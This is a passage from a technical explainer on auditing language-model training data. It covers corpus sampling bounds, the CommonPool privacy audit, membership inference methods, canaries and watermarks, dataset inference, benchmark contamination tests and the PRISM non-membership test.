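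Readers also need to judge each document without knowing whether the filter kept it. Grossman and Cormack compare reviewers who can guess the filter's decision to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unconscious signals from the questioner. No formula can limit the error that such hints introduce. An auditor can hide the filter's decisions by mixing retained documents with removed and planted ones. The planted documents also give readers a reason to stay alert and let the auditor measure how often they miss something.

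Because 3 million documents would take one person 25 years, an auditor will want a language model to do most of the reading. But the model may miss the same documents as the filter. Suppose a corpus held 100,000 target documents and the filter removed 95,000 of them. In a test on all 100,000, the model also recognises 95%, including 94,000 of the removed documents but only 1,000 of the 5,000 that remain. Its sensitivity on the documents still in the corpus is then 20%, and an auditor who assumes 95% will understate the bound almost fivefold. The correction by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari rules this out by requiring the minimum sensitivity to hold for every target document, not just on average.

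The risk is highest when the same model helped build the filter, as the Llama model did in *Deep Ignorance*. A model from another company may share fewer blind spots, but only human readers can confirm that. Suppose a model labels 3 million retained documents as clean, and people reread 3,000 of them and agree. An auditor who assumes nothing about the model has to treat it as a second filter and count only the 3,000 reread documents as evidence. That sample is consistent with up to about a million leftovers in a billion documents. To get more evidence from the model's labels, the auditor has to measure the model's sensitivity on documents that the filter missed, such as planted ones that got through.

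### Choosing which documents to read

Many filters give every document a score, so the auditor can tell which retained documents came close to removal and sample them more heavily. This is a use of stratified sampling, in which the auditor divides the corpus into groups, samples each group at its own rate and weights the results by group size. Suppose a billion documents remain after filtering, 1,000 of them should have been removed, and 900 of those 1,000 are among the ten million documents with the highest scores. A plain random sample of 30,000 documents has a 3% chance of including at least one of the 1,000. If the auditor takes half of the sample from the ten million highest-scoring documents, the chance rises to 74%.

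However, a clean stratified sample gives a weaker guarantee than a clean plain one. Only 15,000 of its documents come from the other 990 million, so the formula that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give for strata gives an upper limit of about 246,000 leftovers instead of 100,000. The filter under audit also produces the scores, so the documents it failed to recognise may have very low ones. An auditor could therefore spend most of the reading on a plain random sample to support the guarantee, and add a smaller sample of high-scoring documents to look for failures.

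Strata are also useful for parts of the corpus where the filter may be weak, such as one language or one collection of machine-written text. If Russian documents make up 1% of the corpus, a plain sample of 30,000 contains about 300 of them, which can bound the prevalence among Russian documents at 1% at best. To get a tighter bound, an auditor has to sample Russian documents separately.

A conveniently drawn sample can be much less informative than it looks. Developers store a corpus in large files, and neighbouring documents often come from the same website. An auditor might pick 300 files at random and read 100 documents from each, 30,000 in total. But if leftovers occur in clusters that fill whole files, these amount to only 300 independent draws, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.01%. If the auditor instead draws each document separately from the entire corpus, the 0.01% bound holds however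 the leftovers cluster. After a hit, the rest of that file is a good place to look for more, but documents found that way don't count toward the random sample.

The auditor also has to decide what a random draw represents, because developers sometimes repeat a valuable collection several times during training. If the claim concerns what the model learned from, a document used five times in training should be five times as likely to be selected as a document used once.

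### Who draws the sample, and when

A developer who controls the sample can make almost any corpus look clean. If 100,000 unwanted documents remain in a corpus of a billion, about one in twenty random samples of 30,000 documents will contain none of them. A developer who privately draws 20 such samples has a 64% chance of getting at least one clean sample to show the auditor. A developer who knows which documents the auditor will read can remove the unwanted ones before the audit.

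The developer therefore has to fix the corpus first, preferably by publishing a commitment, and the auditor has to fix the definition, the sample size and the number of hits allowed. The sample should be drawn only after that, with random numbers that neither side could choose or predict.

All of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's bounds require a similar separation. After a failed audit, the developer may study the hits and improve the filter, but can't test the new filter on the old sample. If the developer deleted the documents the auditor found, a second check of the same sample would find nothing, regardless of what remained in the rest of the corpus. Even learning only that a filter failed gives the developer some information about the sample.

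Lewis and colleagues describe a milder form of this mistake in legal work. Review teams often recalculate their estimate of recall on the same sample after every batch and stop when it first reaches the target, which makes the estimate too high. In the simplest example, with a target of 50% and a sample of ten relevant documents, the true recall averages about 45%. Drawing a fresh sample for every attempt removes this bias, but the chance of passing by luck still grows with each attempt. A developer with 100,000 leftovers who may try five times, at a 5% risk each time, has a 23% chance of passing at least once.

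### The CommonPool audit

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, used random sampling to test DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of links to 12.8 billion images, with captions, from web crawls between 2014 and 2022. The dataset's curators ran a face detector over the images, and the standard download program blurs every face the detector found. Their documentation describes sensitive data as highly likely, and they did not claim the dataset was free of personal data.

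The researchers downloaded a published random sample of 12.8 million entries, 0.1% of the total. About 21% of the links no longer worked. There were too many images to review by hand, so software flagged likely cases and people checked them.

To find résumés, the team used a program that extracted the text from each image and searched it for words such as "curriculum vitae". The team could download 3,634 of the flagged images, and 805 of these showed a legible document that was not obviously invented. The researchers then searched for each person online and counted a document only if a public profile or news report matched at least three details, such as job title and year of graduation. This left 168 documents. Scaled up to the whole dataset, that gives about 168,000 such résumés, with a 95% interval of 136,000 to 200,000, adjusted for the several estimates the team made at once. Some of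 the 168 documents listed government identification numbers, a disability or children's birth dates.

To test the blurring, Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random entries. It found faces in 1,445 images where the curators' detector had found none. The researchers looked at all 1,445 and found real human faces in 854; the others were drawings or errors. They estimate that the blurring missed faces in 100 to 119 million images across the full dataset. Most of these faces cover less than 400 square pixels, so many would be hard to identify from the image alone. But the researchers also found clear pictures of people with their names.

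Both estimates are lower bounds. Their intervals allow for chance in the random draw but not for items the software missed. In a comparison by CommonPool's curators, Rekognition found about 94% of faces and their own detector found 91%. Rekognition probably found a smaller share of the faces the curators' detector missed, because these tended to be smaller and darker. The audit may therefore have the same problem as a language model that misses the same items as a filter.

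A lower bound is enough to show that content is present. The team also found credit cards, driving licences, passports and birth certificates, and one confirmed passport would disprove a claim that the dataset had none. The same sample would be much weaker evidence of absence. Even if the software could recognise every passport and found none in 12.8 million working links, the full dataset could still contain up to 3,000.

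## Testing whether a model saw a particular document

Searching and sampling both require access to the corpus. Paul has only the chatbot, but he can still look for traces of his article in the model's behaviour. Researchers use the term membership inference for guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. They call texts in the training data members and all others non-members, and they call the tests attacks because a successful one can reveal private information.

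At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on the text is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if p is always one half and 1.39 if p is always one quarter. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so an unusually low loss on Paul's article is some evidence that the model trained on it.

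It is hard to know what loss would be usual for that article. Any capable model has a low loss on the ten times table and a high loss on a list of serial numbers. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) showed that a single loss cut-off for all items can work badly. They trained an image classifier on half of a set of 50,000 pictures. Of the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, only 48% had been used in training, close to the 50% expected by chance. None of the 1% with the highest loss had been used in training.

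For that classifier, a very high loss on a picture was good evidence that the picture was not in the training data. This is unlikely to hold for language models. The classifier labeled all its training pictures correctly, but a language model usually trains on most of its corpus only about once and still has a high loss on many of the texts in it.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' own method, the likelihood-ratio attack, estimates what loss to expect for each item separately. The auditor trains many reference models, half of them on data that includes the document and half on data without it. The losses of each half on the document give a bell curve. The auditor then measures the loss of the model under investigation and calculates

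Λ = (probability of this loss if the document was in the data) / (probability of this loss if it was not).

Suppose the models trained without Paul's article have an average loss of 2.50 on it, those trained with it average 2.46, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.04. A chatbot loss of 2.44 is then about 2.7 times as likely if the article was in the data as if it wasn't. If the two curves are accurate, a test that uses this ratio detects at least as many training documents as any other test based on the loss at the same false positive rate.

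With 256 reference models, the attack found 8.4% of the members in the picture experiment at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the simple cut-off found none. A version that needs less computation uses only reference models trained without the item and measures how unusual the observed loss is compared with theirs. It found at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack.

For a large language model, even one reference model may be too expensive to train. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) still describes retraining as the main obstacle to using such attacks in routine audits.

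### Min-K%++

Cheaper attacks use only the model under investigation. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Min-K%, which averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens in a text, usually the lowest 20%. The idea is that an unfamiliar text is more likely to contain a few very surprising words. But a word can also be improbable because many others would have fitted equally well, as with a surname. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, therefore compare each token with the alternatives at the same point:

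score(xₜ) = (ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − μₜ) / σₜ.

Here μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability when the next token is drawn at random from the model's predictions. A document's score is the average of its lowest 20% of token scores, and a higher score suggests that the model was trained on the document.

Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of one half, and "cat" and "horse" one quarter each. The three log-probabilities are −0.69, −1.39 and −1.39. Weighted by probability, their mean is −1.04 and their standard deviation is 0.35. The next token's score is therefore +1 if it is "dog" and −1 if it is "cat".

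### How dates inflated the early results

Researchers usually summarise an attack by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. Min-K% reached an average of 0.72 in the 2023 study, and researchers reported about 0.8 for later attacks.

Most of these tests used WikiMIA, a benchmark whose members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and whose non-members are pages about events from 2023 onwards. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, removed this difference in dates by testing five attacks on the Pythia models, whose training data, The Pile, has a separate test portion from the same sources and period. AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code. When they replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles written after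 August 2023, the best attack's AUC on the largest model rose from 0.58 to 0.80, with the same model and members.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, went further and did not use the model at all. On WikiMIA, a simple classifier based only on which words a text contained found 94.7% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack. Just checking whether a text mentioned a date in 2023 or later gave 52.3%. They beat the published attacks on all eight benchmarks they examined, including one whose members and non-members were scientific papers from consecutive months. Papers from the later month, March 2023, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to mention GPT-4, which came out in March.

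*Gap-K%* (2026) still reports results on the flawed WikiMIA benchmark, alongside a fairer benchmark based on The Pile. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) acknowledges that an updated version of WikiMIA with later dates probably has the same flaw.

### Stronger attacks on language models

The weak results could mean that training leaves little trace of a single document, or only that attacks using little compute miss it. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 language models with up to one billion parameters and ran the more compute-intensive likelihood-ratio attack with 128 reference models. For models trained for one pass over their data, AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. Ten passes raised it to 0.80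 for one model.

Even the most confident verdicts were often wrong. Half of the candidate documents were members, as were 713 of the 1,000 with the highest scores. Changing the order of the training data could also flip the verdicts on many documents. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concludes that the attack is better at ranking items by risk than at identifying a reliable set of members.

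Attacks without reference models have improved little on fair tests. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports a comparison on The Pile in which Min-K%++, with the largest model, reached an AUC of 0.60 on Wikipedia, 0.54 on general web pages and 0.55 on medical papers. Code was again the exception, at 0.82.

### The OLMo 2 experiment

The best evidence on single documents comes from an October 2026 experiment with OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published the model's training data and the exact order in which it was used. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the model's mid-training on 50 billion tokens and replaced about 0.2% of the data with chosen documents. The institute's original model serves as a comparison because it was trained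 on the same data in the same order, apart from those replacements.

The researchers formed 7,814 pairs of documents, mainly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The documents in each pair came from the same source and were similar in length and difficulty for the model. A coin flip decided which one went into the training data. The researchers inserted most of the chosen documents once, but inserted some papers 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 times.

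To verify that the documents were new to the model, the team searched 8.3 tebibytes of the model's earlier and current training data for shared passages of at least 40 words, and removed 156 candidates. Shorter overlaps and heavy paraphrases could remain, so even this experiment is limited by what a corpus search can detect.

The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents in which the model was trained once on one document and never on the other. Training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2.2% more likely on average, after subtracting the change in its partner. In 85% of pairs, the document used in training gained more than its partner. The effect was too consistent to be due to chance, but too small compared with the variation between documents to identify many of the training documents. The table shows how much a reference model helped when the researchers applied one threshold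 to all documents.

| Reference model | AUC | Members found at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores) | 0.566 | 1.6% |
| OLMo 2 before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% |
| Same data in a different order | 0.745 | 3.7% |
| The twin | 0.767 | 3.8% |

Adjusting the comparison with the twin for random variation between tokens raised the share of documents found from 3.8% to 8.8%. The kind of document mattered more. With a separate threshold for each source, the unadjusted comparison found 52% of the StackExchange posts, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5% of the full arXiv papers.

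Repetition also made detection easier. The average effect grew in proportion to the number of copies, and the share of papers found rose from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. These percentages are rough because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies.

Training on other arXiv papers also raised the log-probability of the held-out arXiv papers, by 0.042 per token. The inserted papers gained less, 0.023 per token, from their own inclusion. Without comparable papers that were not in the training data, an auditor could easily mistake a model trained on similar papers for one trained on this paper.

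Much of the documents' effect on the model faded during training. Documents inserted in the first sixth of the run kept at most 21% of their peak effect, while those inserted near the end kept about 82%. The early documents had a larger effect at first, because the model changes more per step early in the run, so both groups had similar effects by the end of training.

Banaei and colleagues then turned both models into chatbots using the institute's full post-training: fine-tuning, training on preferred answers and reinforcement learning. About 89% of the average effect remained. Individual documents became harder to rank, with AUC falling from 0.767 to 0.697, and the documents with the strongest traces were often not the same ones as before.

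The experiment covers one small model and a late stage of its training. A document that appears early in pre-training, with trillions of tokens after it, may leave a fainter trace, and a larger model may retain more. Combining evidence from many documents works much better than testing one, but it shows only whether the model trained on the collection.

### Why the false positive rate is usually unknown

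Banaei and colleagues could measure false positives because a coin flip had decided which documents the model read. Paul can't randomize what a finished chatbot was trained on. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that someone in his position therefore can't establish the test's false positive rate. In Paul's case, that rate is the share of models trained without his article that the test would wrongly flag. Measuring it would require training many such models with the developer's data and methods, but Paul knows neither and couldn't afford the training.

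Researchers have tried to estimate the rate from other texts, and Zhang and colleagues object to each approach:

- Articles published after the model's training data ends are certain to be non-members, but they differ from older ones in the ways that misled the early studies.
- Comparing articles from just before and just after that date reduces the difference. However, the test then works only for articles from a narrow period, and the developer may have copied the newspaper's site months earlier.
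- Unpublished drafts of the same article are closer still, but publication changes the rest of the web. If J. K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list, a model trained on none of the books would still find "Harry Potter" more likely than the rejected names, because it had read reviews and fan pages.

A developer could use this weakness in court. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagine an auditor who presents pictures that a model allegedly trained on. The developer responds with new pictures that closely resemble them, and the attack flags those too. In their experiments with image classifiers, the false positive rate on lookalikes was up to several thousand times the rate for the whole dataset.

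### Canaries, watermarks and extraction

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. The first is a canary, a random marked text that someone deliberately places in the data. Suppose Paul writes 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it in the code of his web page. Later he measures the model's loss on all 1,000. If the model never trained on the chosen string, that string is equally likely to have any rank, so the chance that it is among the ten lowest losses is at most 1%. In general, if a test counts a string as seen when its loss is among the k lowest of N, its false positive rate is at most k/N. Paul doesn't need to know anything about the training data, but he has to choose the string at random. Publishing it also must not affect other pages, so it should be meaningless and invisible to readers.

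Some benchmarks use a similar device. The files of BIG-bench, a large public collection of test tasks, contain a fixed random identifier and a request to keep the data out of training corpora. A developer can find and delete every file that contains the identifier. If a model can reproduce the identifier, some text containing it was almost certainly in the corpus, although that text may have discussed the identifier without including the test questions. If the model can't, the questions may still have been in the corpus, because people often copy questions without the identifier, and a dishonest developer could delete the identifier and keep the questions.

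The second kind of evidence is a watermark. The owner uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and has a language model write or rewrite the text with a slight preference for green ones. A model trained on enough of this text will also favour green words, and the owner can calculate how unlikely that would be by chance. According to Zhang and colleagues, detection can work when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. Like a canary, a watermark must be added before publication, so it can't help with articles already online.

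The third method, extraction, requires no preparation. If Paul's chatbot continues a long and unpredictable passage word for word from a short prompt, coincidence is very unlikely. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations, which is enormous for a newspaper article. Even a long match shows only that the model trained on the passage in some form, perhaps just near-copies.

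Failing to extract a document from a model is weak evidence that the model never saw it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on Wikipedia passages in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. They counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a one-in-1,000 chance of producing its continuation. Only 1.42% of passages were extractable word for word, and 2.57% when small differences were allowed. Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of the 713 training examples that their attack had correctly ranked among its top 1,000. They estimate that a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest one would take about 230,000 attempts.

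### What a negative result is worth

All of these methods aim to show that a document was present. A developer who claims that it is absent would like to use a negative result as evidence, and how much that result proves depends on the test's power. Suppose an auditor thinks a document is equally likely to be present or absent, and uses a test with 5% power and a 1% false positive rate. After a negative result, the chance that the document is present is

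(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 49%.

The negative result is almost no evidence of whether the model saw the document, because the test would very probably have been negative either way. The next table repeats the calculation using the power measured in the OLMo 2 experiment.

| Document and test | Power | Chance of presence after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Read once, no reference model | 1.6% | 49.8% |
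| Read once, compared with the twin | 3.8% | 49.3% |
| StackExchange post read once, compared with the twin | 52% | 32.7% |
| arXiv paper read eight times, compared with the twin | 79% | 17.5% |

To bring the chance below 5%, the test would need a power of about 95%.

A 1% false positive rate suits someone who wants to accuse a developer. An auditor checking for absence could accept more false alarms to gain power. If the scores of members and non-members followed bell curves of equal width, the twin's AUC of 0.767 would correspond to about 85% power at a 50% false positive rate. A negative result would then lower the chance that the document was present from 50% to about 23%, but half of all absent documents would fail the test. Without a reference model, a negative result would lower that chance only to 45%.

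A negative result may also apply only to the exact version the auditor tested. Duan and colleagues replaced one randomly chosen token in texts that a model had trained on. At a threshold that flagged 10% of real non-members, the attack flagged fewer than 1% of these altered members, because the odd token made the text more surprising. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the model had trained on the LaTeX source of some papers. When the researchers tested it on text taken from the PDF versions, the effect was only about a third as large. An auditor who has a PDF could easily miss a paper that the developer had collected as LaTeX.

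A negative result is evidence of absence when the same test has detected canaries of the same kind in the same model. Before training, the auditor prepares these canaries, which are harmless documents that resemble the target content, and randomly selects some to insert into the corpus. The inserted canaries must bypass the filter and reach the model, unlike documents planted to test the filter. After training, the auditor tests for all the canaries, estimating the false positive rate from those left out and the power from those inserted. If the test detects all of 59 inserted canaries, its power for such documents is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. A negative result for the target document then lowers the probability that it was in the corpus from 50% to about 5%. If the test detects only three of the 59, a negative result is almost no evidence that the target is absent.

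The canaries have to match the target in length, style, number of copies and position in the training run. Random strings are a poor substitute for prose. In the OLMo 2 experiment, artificial texts, some of them random tokens, showed more than twice the average effect of real documents, and their scores varied erratically between training runs. The auditor also has to confirm how often the developer inserted the canaries, since secretly repeating them would make the test look more powerful than it is.

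If Banaei and colleagues' results hold for other models, most canaries that a model reads once will go undetected, and the auditor will learn that the test can't support a claim of absence. The test could still rule out heavy repetition. Their comparison with the twin detected all 40 papers the model had read 32 times, which implies a power of at least 93%. If a paper was equally likely to be in the data 32 times or not at all, a negative result would lower the chance that it was in the data from 50% to 7% or less.

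## Testing whether a model saw a whole dataset

A developer who copied one article from Paul's newspaper probably copied hundreds. The newspaper can therefore test whether the chatbot trained on its archive. Pooling many articles can reveal an effect too small to detect in any one of them.

The OLMo 2 experiment shows how much pooling helps. In Banaei and colleagues' pairs of similar documents, the log-probability of the document used in training rose by 0.0221 more per token than that of its partner. The standard deviation across pairs was 0.0309, so a single pair could easily point the wrong way. Averaging over n pairs divides this random variation by √n. With 13 pairs, it falls to

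0.0309 / √13 ≈ 0.0086,

and the effect is about 2.6 times as large. A test with a 5% false positive rate then has 80% power. By the same calculation, 22 pairs give 95% power, enough for a negative result to lower the chance of presence from 50% to 5%. These figures assume a reference model as close as the twin. With the published checkpoint from before mid-training as the reference, Banaei and colleagues needed 87 pairs for 80% power, and 95% would take about 150.

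Pooling does not remove a consistent difference between the two groups. Suppose an auditor compares arXiv papers the model never saw with unseen text of another kind. If the model was trained on similar papers, the auditor could wrongly conclude that it was trained on these, and adding more papers would make that conclusion look more certain.

### Dataset inference

In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) developed a pooled test for language models. It needs a suspect set, which the model may have trained on, and a held-out set, which it cannot have seen. The two sets must be as similar as if texts had been assigned to them at random. They suggest comparing a writer's published chapters with unpublished drafts. However, publishing the chapters also changes what the rest of the web contains.

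The auditor splits both sets in half and calculates 52 scores from the model's predictions for every text in the first halves. The scores include the loss, Min-K%, the change in loss when typos are added or synonyms swapped, and comparisons with other models. No single score works for every kind of text, so the auditor fits a linear regression to find the combination that best separates the suspect texts from the held-out ones.

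The auditor then applies this combination to the second halves and runs a one-sided t-test, which checks whether the suspect texts look more like training data on average. The test gives a p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the model had trained on neither set. Maini and colleagues treat a p-value below 0.1 as evidence of training, so even a valid test would wrongly flag about one unused dataset in ten.

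In tests on the Pythia models and 20 parts of The Pile, the method detected training on all 20 parts using 1,000 texts from each set. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough. The method raised no false alarm when it compared two halves of the held-out text.

A high p-value means only that the test did not find evidence of training. In *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran dataset inference, with a stricter threshold of 0.05, on a small model that had trained on five datasets. The test detected two of the five. For a set of PubMed texts, the p-value was 0.775 for the model that had trained on them and 0.604 for one that had not.

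A test can also miss training data because the model is small. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) tested OpenAI models on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, which one of them founded. They gave each model a real paragraph and three machine-written paraphrases and counted how often it picked the original, a test that needs only the model's answers, not its probabilities. They then measured how well a book's average score separated older books from those published after the model's training data ended. For text behind the paywall, the AUC was 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.56 for the smaller GPT-4o Mini, which has the same cut-off date. They report that GPT-4o Mini was not trained on this text, but also say that a smaller model may remember less. If both models were trained on the same books, the result for GPT-4o Mini is a false negative.

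### Held-out sets that do not match

Because the regression learns whatever separates the two sets, any consistent difference between them can be mistaken for evidence of training. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, collected posts by a single blogger, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a Pythia model on some of them. When they compared two groups of posts the model had never seen, dataset inference wrongly indicated training every time, with p-values of 0.002 or less.

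A separate classifier could barely tell the two groups apart, with an AUC between 0.52 and 0.59. But the researchers took between 5 and 25 passages from each post, and passages from the same post share its subject and vocabulary. Like neighbouring documents in a corpus file, they are not independent, so the test probably treated a few unusual posts as a large amount of evidence.

Zhao and colleagues propose generating the held-out set by machine. They train a generator on part of the suspect set and have it complete passages from the rest. They then compare two classifiers for telling real endings from generated ones. The first uses only the wording, and the second also uses the suspect model's scores. If the second does better, the scores must contain some evidence of training.

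This remedy needs more text than most benchmarks contain. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested it with 2,000 documents per set. Wording alone distinguished the generated endings from the real ones with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, and only 12 of 32 verdicts were correct. When the generator could learn from nearly a full part of The Pile, 23 were correct.

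Zarzecki and colleagues ran 335 checks with three pooled methods, and 201 gave the correct result. Ordinary dataset inference produced both false positives and false negatives. OLMo 2 had trained on the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not on those of two other benchmarks, MMLU and DROP. Dataset inference flagged all three sets as training data at each of the three model sizes. A benchmark's training and test questions may differ in style or difficulty, so one set is a poor substitute for unseen questions of the other kind.

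In seven medical models, by contrast, the test missed every case of training on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Two of the models were versions of MedGemma, which Google built on its Gemma 3 models. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude from low scores that Gemma 3 itself probably did not train on the GSM8K questions, but those scores are weak evidence because the test missed known training in such closely related models.

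### The published order of a benchmark

The order of questions in a benchmark file is often arbitrary. When it is, a model that has never seen the file should assign that order no higher probability than any other. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses this to test for contamination without a held-out set or a reference model.

In the simplest version, the auditor joins the questions in their published order, measures the log-probability of the whole text, and repeats this for 99 random orders. If the model did not train on the file, the published order has only a 1% chance of ranking first among the 100. Oren and colleagues' main version, which is more sensitive, cuts the file into 50 blocks, shuffles the questions within each block many times, and records how much higher the log-probability of the published order is than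 the average for the shuffled orders. A t-test checks whether the average difference across the blocks is above zero.

To measure the test's power, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20.2 billion tokens, mostly Wikipedia, with ten benchmark files mixed in. They inserted three of the files once each, and the test missed all three, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. It detected all seven files that they had inserted at least ten times, with p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less. In a second experiment, the test became reliable at about four copies.

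The test's false positive rate is low only if the dataset's order is arbitrary. If the questions were numbered or sorted by subject, even a model that never saw the dataset could assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues therefore also tested a model trained only on medical papers, which could not have seen the benchmarks. They excluded 14 of MMLU's many files because the test gave a positive result on them for this model or for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU.

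They tested public models including LLaMA 2 and Mistral, and most results were negative. They conclude that these models are unlikely to have seen most of the files more than two to ten times. This limit is useful, but it assumes that the models remember order about as well as the one they trained. The test also detects only copies of the file in its original order, so it would miss questions that a developer had shuffled or that were scattered across web pages in the corpus.

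If a benchmark file gets past the filter, deduplication will usually reduce it to a single copy, and the test can't detect a file that the model was trained on only once.

### Old questions against new ones

If the main concern is an inflated score, an auditor can measure the inflation directly by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the model's scores on the old and new questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8K, using 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, that people wrote without help from a language model.

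The comparison works only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones. The researchers matched the number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained only on text from before GSM8K came out, also scored about the same on both sets.

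Some models did up to eight percentage points worse on the new problems, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families showed a drop. The leading models of mid-2024 showed little or none.

A drop does not prove that the test questions were in the corpus. The developer may have trained on very similar problems or chosen the version of the model that scored best on GSM8K. Models that gave the GSM8K questions a higher probability tended to show larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops gave the questions a fairly low probability.

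If a model's score doesn't drop on new problems, that is only weak evidence that the original questions were absent from its training data. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the researchers think it unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone. A strong enough model can solve the new problems whether or not it saw the original ones. By June 2024, the best models scored above 95% on GSM8K, which leaves almost no room for a drop.

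Even below that ceiling, small drops are hard to detect. For a model that scores about 80% on both GSM8K's 1,319 test questions and the 1,205 new ones, the difference between the two scores has a margin of error of about three percentage points. If the leak also raises scores on the new questions, as happened with the second half of the MuSR mysteries in Spiesberger and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, the comparison will show little or no drop.

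A negative result may still be enough for someone choosing between models, because it means the model solves new problems about as well as the published ones, whatever was in the corpus.

### PRISM, a direct test of absence

The tests so far start by assuming that the model did not train on the dataset and look for evidence that it did. Shetty and colleagues at JPMorgan tried to reverse this with PRISM, a method published in March 2026 that looks for positive evidence that a model did not train on a dataset. PRISM needs the model's probabilities for every possible next token, but no held-out texts.

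PRISM compares three models:

- The target is the model under investigation.
- The reference is an open model that cannot have trained on the dataset, for instance because its developer released it before the dataset existed.
- The distilled reference is a copy of the reference that the auditor fine-tunes on the dataset while also training it to imitate the target's predictions. It stands in for a target that did train on the dataset.

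The auditor trains the distilled reference to minimise

(1 − λ) × (loss on the dataset) + λτ² × (distance from the target's predictions).

Here λ sets the weight on imitation, and τ smooths the predictions so that less likely tokens count for more. Shetty and colleagues use λ = 0.7 and τ = 2.

Each model then gives every document a Min-K%++ score, which measures how surprising its least expected tokens are, and the auditor ranks the documents by score. The Spearman rank correlation, ρ, compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Two models that have never seen the documents should find roughly the same ones difficult, and training on them should disturb the ranking. The test statistic is

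Δ = ρ(reference, target) − ρ(distilled reference, target).

Pythia-1b, which had not trained on the PubMed texts, ranked the documents much more like the reference model that had not trained on them (correlation 0.844) than like the one that had (0.513), so Δ was 0.331.

To find out whether chance could explain a positive Δ, the auditor uses a bootstrap. A program draws 10,000 new samples from the dataset, each as large as the original, and may pick the same document more than once. It recalculates Δ for each sample, and the p-value is

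p = (1 + number of samples with Δ ≤ 0) / 10,001.

If PRISM's p-value is below 0.05, Shetty and colleagues conclude that the target model did not train on the dataset. The smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001.

The researchers tested PRISM on eight datasets of 359 to 990 documents, including Enron e-mails, court documents and Reddit posts. Four Pythia models had trained on none of these datasets, and PRISM cleared all 32 combinations of model and dataset, with p-values of 0.0001 or 0.0002. The researchers also trained the smallest model, Pythia-410m, further on part of each dataset and six billion tokens of other text. With the main reference models, PRISM cleared none of the parts this model had trained on.

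Finally, they tested the same model on the eight parts they had held back. PRISM correctly found that seven had not been used in training. The result for PubMed was inconclusive (p = 0.84), so training on other text can evidently disturb a ranking too.

### How PRISM can clear a dataset the model trained on

PRISM's null hypothesis is that Δ is zero or negative, not that the model trained on the dataset. The 5% limit on errors therefore applies only to wrongly concluding that Δ is positive. If a model trained on a dataset but Δ is still positive, a large enough sample will lead PRISM to conclude, wrongly, that the model did not train on it.

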